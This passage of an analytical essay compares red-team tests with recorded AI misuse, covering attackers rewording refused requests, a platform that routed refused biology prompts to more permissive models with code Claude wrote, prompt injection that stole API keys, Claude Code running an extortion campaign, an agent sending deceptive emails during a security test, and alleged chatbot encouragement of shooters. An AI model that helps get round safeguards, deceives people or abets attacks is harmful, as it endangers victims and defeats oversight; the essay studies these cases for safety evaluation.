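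Other attackers reword the request or accept a weaker result. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and carried on. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead.

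The attackers Anthropic describes put much of their effort into getting and keeping access to the model. They hid their location, opened throwaway accounts, bought access from unauthorised resellers and stole API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Red-teamers usually have permission to use the model, so their tests leave out this work and the risk of losing the account. But a ban may stop an attacker only briefly. One operator whom Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days.

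It is hard to measure how often attackers use elaborate jailbreaks. Guru and colleagues counted the tasks people wanted Claude to do, but not the methods they used to get it to comply. The case studies suggest that attackers usually rely on ordinary requests and simple pretexts, with technical jailbreaks much less prominent. But prompt injection is no longer confined to research. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used it to extract API keys from an AI company's testing system, then tried similar techniques on about thirty other AI companies in four days.

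### Which models attackers choose

A red-team test usually pits one attacker against one model, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that real attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. In an earlier case, OpenAI found a group, probably Russian, using ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another developer's video generator.

The clearest example of switching models to avoid a refusal is a platform that Anthropic investigated in 2026. It served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. After Claude blocked a request about making a virus more dangerous, Anthropic found that the platform's developers had built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. They later sent biology prompts straight to more permissive models and used an automated test to check that prompts Claude would reject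 never reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers had described the problem as excessive refusals.

Switching models can leave a user with a less capable one. A researcher who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's filters confined the work to the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models had given mainly clerical help. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment is plausible because the models could not do expert-level biology. In the formula for added harm, a filter that doesn't completely stop someone (so that q stays high) may still reduce s1 by leaving them with a worse model.

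Use of downloaded open-weight models is harder to trace, but some evidence comes from attackers who also use commercial services. A Chinese military researcher building software for jamming radar used Claude alongside a model run on an internal network. In June 2026, OpenAI couldn't explain why the two Chinese influence campaigns had used an American model even though China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally.

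### Questions about biological weapons and poisons

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT since the previous summer how to build biological weapons and make poisons. Some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, as it had no legal duty to do so. The company had rated GPT-5 as high-risk for biology in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

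The report covers real users, some of whom got past the safeguards, so it is better evidence of actual demand than red-team transcripts are. But the requests don't show what the users intended. Someone might ask how to make a poison because they want to kill a relative, are writing a crime novel, or want to see whether ChatGPT will answer. Journalists and amateur red-teamers would be hard to tell apart from criminals in such a count.

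Uncertainty about intent makes the estimate of harm just as uncertain. Suppose 500 people asked. If 1% meant to act, the number of attempts, A, is 5, and if 20% did, it is 100. All else being equal, the added harm is 20 times greater in the second case. People with a readable guide may still be unable to carry it out. In the eight-week laboratory trial, few novices completed the central tasks, with or without models.

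Intent is unclear even where a developer has studied the users closely. Anthropic's threat report includes five biology cases, including that of the bird flu researcher. All five involved working scientists, and the company writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." In one case, the newer Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, and the work didn't trigger the filters. The same research could help someone weaken a virus for a vaccine or preserve the traits that make it dangerous. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

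In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel reads the threat report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI, and advises readers neither to dismiss it nor to overreact. His reading is plainly right for the hackers and fraudsters in the report, but the biology cases support it less well. In those cases, scientists evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions to do research that could be misused, which falls short of trying to make a weapon.

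### Terrorists and chatbots

The intent of terrorist groups is clearer. The Decoder mentions a recent study which found that they already use every major chatbot and jailbreak them if necessary. This usefully corrects the impression given by the threat reports, in which jailbreaks are less prominent. But "use" could mean translating leaflets or planning a bombing, which have very different consequences.

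A terrorist may not need a jailbreak to get help from a model. In July 2026, counter-terrorism specialists published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They sent each request once, with no jailbreak and no follow-up, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. For the same technical content, models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research.

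The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of requests about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. If those figures hold up, the standard request for bomb instructions is a poor way to measure how much help a terrorist would get, because developers have prepared for it. Refusal rates on such requests would make a model look safer than it is when asked about the logistics of an attack.

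The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that its designers had identified. The testers wrote the requests themselves, so the results can't show how often terrorists make such requests. The baseline was an automated web search meant to match what a competent person would find. This makes the pilot more informative than a bare success rate, but nobody measured whether people did better with the answers.

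### What developers can't see

A developer sees only its own accounts, detects only some of the misuse on them, and publishes only some of what it detects. The number of published cases is therefore

Published cases = actual cases × share detected × share published

From February 2024 to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks misusing its models. The total number of such networks would be about 80 if OpenAI detected half of them and reported every one it found, or about 4,000 if it detected a tenth and reported a tenth of those. Outsiders don't know what share OpenAI detected or what share of those it reported, and OpenAI itself can't know what share it detected.

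Detection also depends on how careful the attackers are. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use a service, and the developer catches half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. It will catch 50 careless attackers and 5 careful ones, and might conclude that 91% of attackers are careless when the true figure is 50%. Jailbreaks that avoid every alarm are likely to be missing from the record for the same reason. But the record may also overstate the share of misuse that involves jailbreaks, since clumsy jailbreaks set off alarms that a bland request for marketing copy does not.

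Developers sometimes learn about misuse only because somebody else tells them. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic found the operator in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group. The platform for virologists had used a service that did not retain the content of its requests. Once an attacker posts a fake article or sends a fraudulent message, the developer has to rely on public sources to learn what happens next.

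Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. A developer may also want to publish cases that make its monitoring look good and hold back those that make its model look dangerous. The number and severity of published cases are therefore weak evidence of how common misuse is.

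Trends in recorded misuse are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 accounts they studied a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers were asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, which is worrying, but the researchers accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

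The score also differs from an estimate of harm. It adds how threatening the person is, how much the model contributed, and the observed or potential impact, so someone who builds working malware can score highly without an identified victim. Guru and colleagues chose addition because multiplying the components would have given such a person a score of zero. Addition makes sense for deciding whom to investigate first. The formula for added harm multiplies its terms because it has a different purpose, so malware that nobody deploys adds no harm.

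### The PromptLock mistake

A recorded case of misuse may not involve an attacker. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the discovery of the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. PromptLock used an open-weight model to write parts of its attack code as it ran. ESET had not seen it used in any attack and thought it might be a proof of concept, but the news spread as a warning about a new criminal tool.

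PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, where ESET found it. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, people had mistaken evidence of plausibility for evidence of observed use. The prototype showed that a model could write ransomware on the fly, but not that criminals were doing so. Anyone who had entered it in a database of criminal incidents would have had to remove it.

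That November, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were using AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that changed their behaviour while running. People had wrongly taken PromptLock as evidence of such use.

### Tests that imitate recorded misuse

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for developers, argue for tests that look more like actual misuse. They distinguish a model from the product built on it and from the wider system, which includes monitoring, staff and users. Testing the model alone would miss that a harmless model may become dangerous when a product lets it run code or make payments, and that a model that sometimes gives a bad answer may be tolerable in a system that detects and bans persistent offenders.

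Wang and colleagues want every test to start from a realistic threat model, including how many attackers there are and whether they can keep trying. A test of a closed chatbot should assume a limited number of attempts, because the developer can suspend the attacker's account, while a test of an open-weight model should assume that attackers will retrain it to remove its refusals. Testers should prioritize long conversations over single messages and also try to get past the monitoring.

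No test will match reality exactly, so Wang and colleagues ask testers to describe the gap. A red-teamer may have more skill than a real attacker but less motivation. The gap is wider when the test uses a proxy attack. Wang and colleagues also warn against trusting success rates, since a tester can lower them by adding failed attempts.

The threat reports support most of this advice, especially the emphasis on long sessions and on monitoring. They also suggest that a limit on attempts is realistic for only some attackers. Someone with more stolen keys or new accounts can continue after a ban, and a suspended key may belong to an innocent customer.

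In November 2026, Scale AI published *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), which reports the results of sending 1,849 human-written prompts to six models that September. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for winning a model's cooperation. The highest-scoring open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%.

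Attackers can choose among these models. Someone with access to both the open-weight model and one of the two best closed models could get a violating answer to 44% to 45% of the prompts. The closed model's safeguards barely affect whether this person gets an answer, although they may affect how good it is. Oathout and colleagues similarly argue that if a closed model refuses to explain an ordinary security tool, a legitimate developer loses help and an attacker goes elsewhere.

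Their general method scores the request and the response separately. Graders first judge the request without seeing the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then estimate how much the user would still have to do. Someone given only an explanation must write the program themselves and then choose whom to attack, while someone given working code only has to choose whom to attack. The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. A working scanner for security flaws is a medium-level failure if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. The method also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

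This is a clear improvement on counting every forbidden answer equally, and it sensibly accounts for the two tricks attackers use most. Graders ignore cover stories and score what the user actually requested, and they judge a conversation as a whole in case someone has split a harmful task into harmless pieces. Scale AI calls its second score "capability uplift", but graders estimate it from the text without running a trial.

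The published percentages are based on a simpler rule, under which a model grader marked an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. Each prompt was a single message, whereas most of the accounts studied by Guru and colleagues misused Claude as a coding agent. Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing models as coding agents. Their categories resemble what attackers do, but they do not say that they took the prompts from recorded cases.

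A developer could build a test from the requests of accounts it has banned, in the proportions in which they occurred. This test would be more realistic than a set of questions about making bombs, but it would leave out misuse the developer never detected, so it would measure how well the safeguards stop the kinds of attacker the developer already catches.

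## Harms with identified victims

Most misuse that developers record ends with a banned account, and nobody finds out whether it hurt anyone. In fewer cases, police, courts or developers can identify the people or organisations that suffered a loss.

A threat model describes an attack that might happen. Once there is a victim, investigators can measure the loss in injuries or dollars instead of assuming a value for D, as the formula for added harm requires. They can check their account of what caused the harm against chat logs, receipts and witnesses. The victim or a surviving relative can report the crime or sue, and a lawsuit may reveal internal decisions that a developer would not put in a threat report.

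### Use, help and necessity

"The attacker used ChatGPT to plan it" can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

- Use: the attacker consulted a model while preparing the harm. A log of the questions is enough to establish this.
- Help: the model's output made the attack easier, quicker or worse. This takes the answers as well as the questions, and some sign that the attacker acted on them.
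- Necessity: the harm would not have happened without the model. This depends on what the attacker would have done otherwise, which no log contains.

If researchers knew s1 and s0, the chances of success with and without the model, they could estimate how often the model was necessary. Assume that the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. Then, among the successful attacks by people who had its help,

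Share that needed the model = (s1 − s0) / s1

In the hypothetical common crime, the model raises the chance of success from 1.0% to 1.1%, so 9% of successful attackers would have failed without it. In the hypothetical difficult attack, it raises the chance from 0.01% to 1%, so the share is 99%. Civil courts usually ask whether something was more likely than not a cause, and the share passes 50% only if the model more than doubles the attacker's chance of success.

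Nobody has measured s1 or s0 for a car bomb or a shooting, so people have to argue from the details of each real case about whether the model was necessary. The calculation also covers only attackers who would have made the attempt anyway. If a model's responses persuaded someone to attack, the model was necessary for the harm, however easy the attack was.

### Bombings

On New Year's Day 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck blew up. *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the explosion slightly injured seven people and did the hotel virtually no damage. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said this was the first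 US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device" (MS NOW, *New Year's incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*). OpenAI replied in a statement printed by Carrier Management (2025) that the information was already public and that ChatGPT had warned against illegal activity.

The two statements are compatible, because McMahill claimed that the model helped and OpenAI in effect denied that it was necessary. OpenAI was probably right, since a special forces soldier could have used a search engine to answer his questions about fireworks and ammunition. The experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's part in the attack should worry anyone.

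In May 2025, Guy Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring numerous people and destroying the building. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application showing that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions about four months earlier. Prosecutors alleged that another man, Daniel Park, had sent Bartkus about 180 pounds of an explosive precursor, paid for 90 pounds more, and spent two weeks at his house, where the two ran experiments. If so, Park supplied chemicals that a chatbot could not, and his help was much more likely than the chatbot's to have been necessary for the bombing. KIRO 7 reported that Park died in federal custody in June 2025, so no jury will weigh the evidence against him.

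In June 2025 police arrested a man in Manhattan over home-made explosive devices. *Emerging Patterns in AI-Assisted Domestic IED Construction* (2026), a short intelligence brief from Black Eagle Group, reports that he said an AI application had told him which chemicals to buy and how to mix them. Prosecutors also found that he had searched the web for the same information, so the case includes a baseline for judging how much the AI application added.

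Black Eagle Group cautions that in all three American cases, the public records contain what the men asked but not what the models answered. The answers may have been accurate, or they may have been the confident nonsense that graders of jailbreaks often count as success. The brief also points out that nobody knows how many people asked similar questions, were refused and gave up. Those cases would be successes for the safeguards, but a count of victims would not include them.

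A deadlier attack took place in November 2025, when a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20. According to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), the plotters' "in-house engineer" had researched the device with ChatGPT and YouTube. The example comes from Tech Against Terrorism, the group behind the July 2026 pilot test of 27 models. The group lists 30 AI-assisted cases, with more than 70 deaths in total. That total includes everyone who died in those attacks, so it doesn't show how many would have survived if the planners hadn't used AI.

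Other counts have the same limit. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It left out propaganda and looked for AI in the preparation of attacks, which makes the count more relevant to physical harm, but a plot qualifies if AI was used, whether or not it helped. The OECD runs a monitor that separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it might. *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), from that monitor, classes terrorists' use of chatbots as an incident and calls the AI's role "pivotal". That word implies that the AI at least helped, and supporting that claim takes more evidence than deaths and a chat log. In June 2026, *Will Generative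 AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire, still found only limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational capability.

Some of the better evidence that AI helps attackers comes from its users. Former members of Boko Haram told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich that the group used chatbots to improve its operations, for instance to make its explosive devices more powerful. They could compare the results with what they had managed before, although they may exaggerate, and an interviewer can't easily check. One of their stories, reported in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, shows that using AI doesn't always help much. A faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and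 eight made the jump.

### Shootings

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, at Florida State University. Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026), the family alleges that the accused man exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and that it explained how to operate weapons, told him when the campus would be busiest and encouraged his delusions. The accused man has pleaded not guilty.

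Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that a journalist obtained chat logs and found that the defendant had received tactical advice from ChatGPT just before the shooting began. The evidence that a chatbot helped is therefore stronger here than in the American bombings. The guns came from the defendant's stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, according to the complaint summarised in EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026).

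OpenAI gave much the same answer as after Las Vegas, that ChatGPT had provided facts anyone could find "broadly across public sources on the internet". This is the search-engine objection used as a legal defence, and it meets only half of the allegation. Public information about opening hours bears on s1 − s0, the improvement in an attacker's chances. The family also alleges encouragement, which bears on whether he would have attacked at all. For someone a model has persuaded to act, the baseline drops out of the formula. (OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged him.)

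Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use does for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts to action. They described cases in which a chatbot's steady encouragement had sped up a user's planning before someone intervened. Their experience deserves some weight, but they mostly see people whose condition has become alarming. They would be unlikely to meet anyone whom a chatbot calmed down or sent to a doctor, so their cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of attacks overall.

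Less is on record about the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier over scenarios involving gun violence. According to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*, the company considered telling the police but decided that the account posed no credible risk of serious physical harm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them. The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack. The public has not seen that account's contents, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to the plan. The dispute is largely about how the company handled a warning, and red-teamers can't find that kind of failure by grading a model's answers.

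Lawsuits over such harms multiplied during 2026. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 by September. Most of them concern the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where 30 new plaintiffs had just brought the number of claims to 37, as Global News reported in *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. A newer suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the chat logs confirm this, the case would be unusually strong evidence that ChatGPT helped a user plan harm, because a search engine does not return a plan written for one person and one target.

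### Extortion, fraud and sexual images

The most detailed record of a model helping a criminal comes from an extortion case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal posed as an authorised security tester. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped during the break-ins, disguised the malware and sorted the stolen files. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand and wrote each victim a ransom note. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

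Anthropic could see what its model had done, so this record shows both that the criminal used the model and that the model helped. It gives less information about the victims' losses. If all 17 organisations had received a demand within that range, the demands would total between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million. But the victims may not have paid what was demanded, and the full harm would also include the cost of repairs and any harm to the patients and employees whose records the criminal took.

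Anthropic concludes that AI let one operator have the impact of a whole criminal team, but the operator might have attacked some of the 17 victims without it. If the same person could have attacked three organisations that month without AI, the model would account for 14 of the victims, but nobody could identify which ones.

The company makes a stronger claim about North Koreans who hold remote jobs at technology firms under false pretences, saying that they appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without AI. If that is right, these workers needed Claude. The fraud may still have been possible without it, because North Korea previously relied on people with extensive technical training and could have assigned more of them to it.

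Fraudsters who clone voices and faces can quickly take a large sum from one victim. In early 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to the police, the employee had been suspicious of the initial message until the call. This is good evidence that AI helped the fraudsters, since the older method, a written message, was apparently failing.

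Sexual images of real people, made without their consent, involve the fewest steps between the use of an AI tool and the harm. The image itself harms the person it depicts, so there is no later step at which the attack might have failed. The Telegram bot that Kapoor and colleagues cited had produced more than 100,000 such images. Someone skilled with Photoshop could have made any one of them, but it is hard to believe that the bot's users would have made 100,000 by hand. As with the extortion, this is a strong argument that the tool was necessary for much of the harm, but a weak argument that it was necessary for any given image.

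### Threats and prompt injection

Red-teamers often ask models for threatening letters. The ransom notes that Claude wrote are probably the best-documented AI-written threats with real recipients. Unlike the letters red-teamers usually request, these notes were backed by files that the criminal had already stolen from the victims with Claude's help. If the notes worked, it was because of those files, without which even a frightening letter would have achieved little.

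A harassment case from Pittsburgh is even further from the stock request. In March 2026 a man pleaded guilty to stalking and violently threatening 11 women. According to court documents cited by Mother Jones, he had relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking. Because the model supplied approval, a test that asks for a threatening letter and records a refusal would have given no warning of this harm.

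Documented losses from prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material a model reads, are still hard to find. The clearest case is the theft of API keys from an AI company's testing system, which Anthropic reported in 2026 without naming the company or giving the keys' value. Many other cases are demonstrations, such as one Willison (2026) describes in which a researcher got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer to a hostile website. Anthropic then fixed the vulnerability. Willison had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, and in August he still hoped he would be wrong.

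He also describes an incident with identified targets and no attacker in the usual sense. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access during a security test, with some of the developers' filters turned off. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and sent the project's maintainers deceptive emails. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

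### A murder manual in court

American courts have already handled a case about murders linked to published instructions. In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and the boy's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Trevor's father had hired Perry, hoping to inherit the $2 million settlement the boy had received for his injuries. Police found a book called *Hit Man* in Perry's apartment, and the families sued its publisher, Paladin Enterprises.

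In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit compared the book with the crime point by point. Perry had followed its advice on how to find a client, where to commit the murders, which weapon to use and how to hide the evidence. The judges had the complete instructions and could match them to what he did, which few chatbot cases come close to allowing.

For the purposes of summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, Paladin conceded in the trial court that Perry had followed the book, that the book had assisted him, and that the company had "intended to attract and assist criminals and would-be criminals". It argued only that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. The trial court agreed, but the Fourth Circuit reversed and sent the case back for trial, holding that the Constitution does not protect a publisher who deliberately helps people commit crimes. Its opinion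 drew on the Justice Department's report on bomb manuals from earlier that year. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which left the Fourth Circuit's ruling in place.

The families were suing Paladin for aiding and abetting, and Paladin had conceded both the assistance and the intent. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Perry would have killed three people without the book, which is the question of necessity, the hardest of the three causal claims. It also did not matter that a would-be killer might have found similar advice elsewhere.

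The ruling is less helpful to families suing an AI developer than it may look, because the Fourth Circuit accepted that the First Amendment might bar liability where a publisher could merely foresee that someone would misuse its information. OpenAI has not conceded any intent like Paladin's, and it trains its models to refuse harmful requests. It has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Chabba's widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Florida's attorney general is also investigating OpenAI for possible aiding and abetting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised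 Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026).

One difference favours the families. The judges in 1997 worried about publishers who address large, general audiences and can't know what each reader intends. ChatGPT answers one person at a time and can use that person's earlier messages. Old red-teaming results might also matter in such a case. A published jailbreak with no victim is weak evidence of harm when it appears, but a lawyer could later cite it to show that the developer knew its safeguards could fail.

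### The tests beside the harms

| Harm | Place in red-team tests | Victims in the cases above |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-making | Stock request | Dead in Delhi; injured in Las Vegas and Palm Springs |
| Drug synthesis and car theft | Stock requests | None |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Common | None |
| A single threatening letter | Stock request | None known to be AI-written |
| Break-ins and extortion with a coding agent | Less common | Possibly 17 or more organisations |
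| Encouragement over a long conversation | Rare | 11 women in Pittsburgh; alleged in two shootings |
| Fraud with cloned voices or faces | Rare in tests of chat models | Arup, about $25 million |
| Sexual images of real people | Rare in tests of text | Women in over 100,000 images from one bot |

The comparison between tests and recorded harms is rough because journalists, police and developers pick up striking cases and miss dull ones. Even so, drugs, car theft and single threatening letters make up a much larger share of the tests than of the recorded cases with victims. The tests mostly miss harms that depend on a long relationship with the user, a model that can take actions, or a convincing imitation of a real person. Bomb-making is the only common test request with a substantial record of victims, though the evidence rarely shows more than that a model was used.

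Testers still often choose familiar subjects. In late 2025 analysts tried a jailbreak on three popular chatbots, asking about explosives, attacks on infrastructure and police, and weak points on the US border. All three gave detailed answers. Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary research would probably have found the same information. Tech Against Terrorism's requests also covered radicalisation, propaganda and acquiring weapons, according to LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*. But it sent each request as a single message, so its test couldn't reproduce what happens when a man who is losing touch with reality exchanges thousands of messages with a chatbot.

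The row for chemical and biological weapons lists no victims, but testers concentrate on these weapons because one successful attack could kill a great many people. The testers want to find the weakness before an attacker does.

### When nobody can name a victim

Critics of red-teaming sometimes ask for a named victim. Asking for one is useful. It helped reveal that PromptLock, which was thought to be criminal ransomware, was a university prototype, and it helps distinguish a plot that killed people from a transcript that alarmed a journalist. But it fails in two ways as a general test of whether a risk is real.

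Counting only harms with identified victims overlooks statistical victims, the people who are harmed by an increased risk but can't be individually identified. If a model increases the number of successful frauds in a city from 1,000 to 1,100 a year, it has created 100 victims, but none of the 1,100 people defrauded can tell whether they are one of them. The same is true of the 14 extra organisations in the extortion example. An analyst can find such victims only by comparing rates.

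The demand also fails for rare disasters, which have no victims until they happen. How reassuring is a clean record? If the chance of harm in each of n independent trials is p, the chance of no harm at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0003, or about one in 3,300. Critics can therefore fairly cite ten thousand harmless trials as strong evidence against a rate of 1%. But a rate of one in 3,300 would still produce about 300 events in a million trials. If each event killed 10,000 people, the average would be three deaths per trial.

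Two results that Willison reports illustrate the rule. Members of the public sent 6,000 emails to an AI assistant to make it leak a secret, and none succeeded, so the upper bound on the success rate is 0.05%. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded, which gives a bound of about 0.4%. But the 720 attempts used only 72 scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the effective n is closer to 72 and the bound is about 4%. Neither result covers an attacker with a method that nobody tried, as Willison warns.

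For the worst harms, the number of attempts is usually small. Even 10,000 conversations about biology may include few or no attempts at a biological attack. If 16 people had made a serious attempt with a model's help and all had failed, the upper bound on their chance of success would be about 17%. Counting time instead of attempts doesn't help much. Four years without a disaster, roughly the period since ChatGPT's release, are compatible with a rate of up to 0.75 disasters a year, and that bound holds only if the models of 2022 and 2026 are equally dangerous.

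The clean record should not be too comforting, because people judge badly when they get no feedback. A weather forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, while someone who estimates the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic may go a whole career without a correction. In July 2025, Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reported that Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had described the threat from generative AI as "purely theoretical" without further evidence of its use. The attacks in Las Vegas and Palm Springs had already happened, and fifteen months later ICCT had listed at least eleven plots. Hall's more specific judgement, that gains might be "incremental rather than dramatic", has held up better.

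Missing feedback can also make people too fearful. Hong and colleagues surveyed experts and forecasters, who expected far more novices to complete the laboratory tasks, with or without models, than actually did. The reply is therefore a reason to look for feedback that arrives before a disaster rather than to assume the worst. A strict demand for victims would exclude such feedback, which includes plots that police have stopped, near misses and controlled trials.

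OpenAI had feedback of this kind when it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack. The warning looks obvious in hindsight, but judging whether the company should have called the police also requires knowing how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 and led to no violence, which only OpenAI can count.

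## Whether weak demonstrations predict later threats

Defenders of red-teaming say that a jailbreak is an early warning, even when its output would be useless to a criminal. Events since the first automated jailbreaks of 2023 make it possible to check parts of this prediction.

### The argument in four steps

Kolter made the argument in his talk, and parts of it appear in the paper on automated attacks that he wrote with Zou and others:

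1. The bomb request is a proxy attack, and the testers' real concern is something worse.
2. The safeguard that failed on the bomb request also guards the worse material, so the same attack would release both.
3. Models are becoming more capable and developers are connecting them to tools, so a jailbroken model will later know more and be able to act.
4. A failure that is harmless today may therefore become dangerous if developers don't fix it.

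Zou and colleagues thought that releasing their attacks would add little harm "for the time being", because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely. They expected the risks to grow as more people adopted language models and built systems that acted on the models' output.

Kolter described a failure that didn't depend on the topic of the request. Shortly before his talk, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. On the day of the release, his team found a string of characters that made it label a bomb-making request as safe, and he said the same string made it label anything as safe. For models that use tools, he was most worried about prompt injection, and he compared giving a model untrusted text to running untrusted code.

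Bomb jailbreaks matter in their own right, not only as stand-ins for something worse. People have died in bombings whose planners consulted chatbots, though the evidence rarely shows that the chatbot helped. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (September 2026) urged developers to treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. But anyone who makes this argument has to answer the objection that bomb instructions can already be found with a search engine.

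### Whether a failure on bombs carries over

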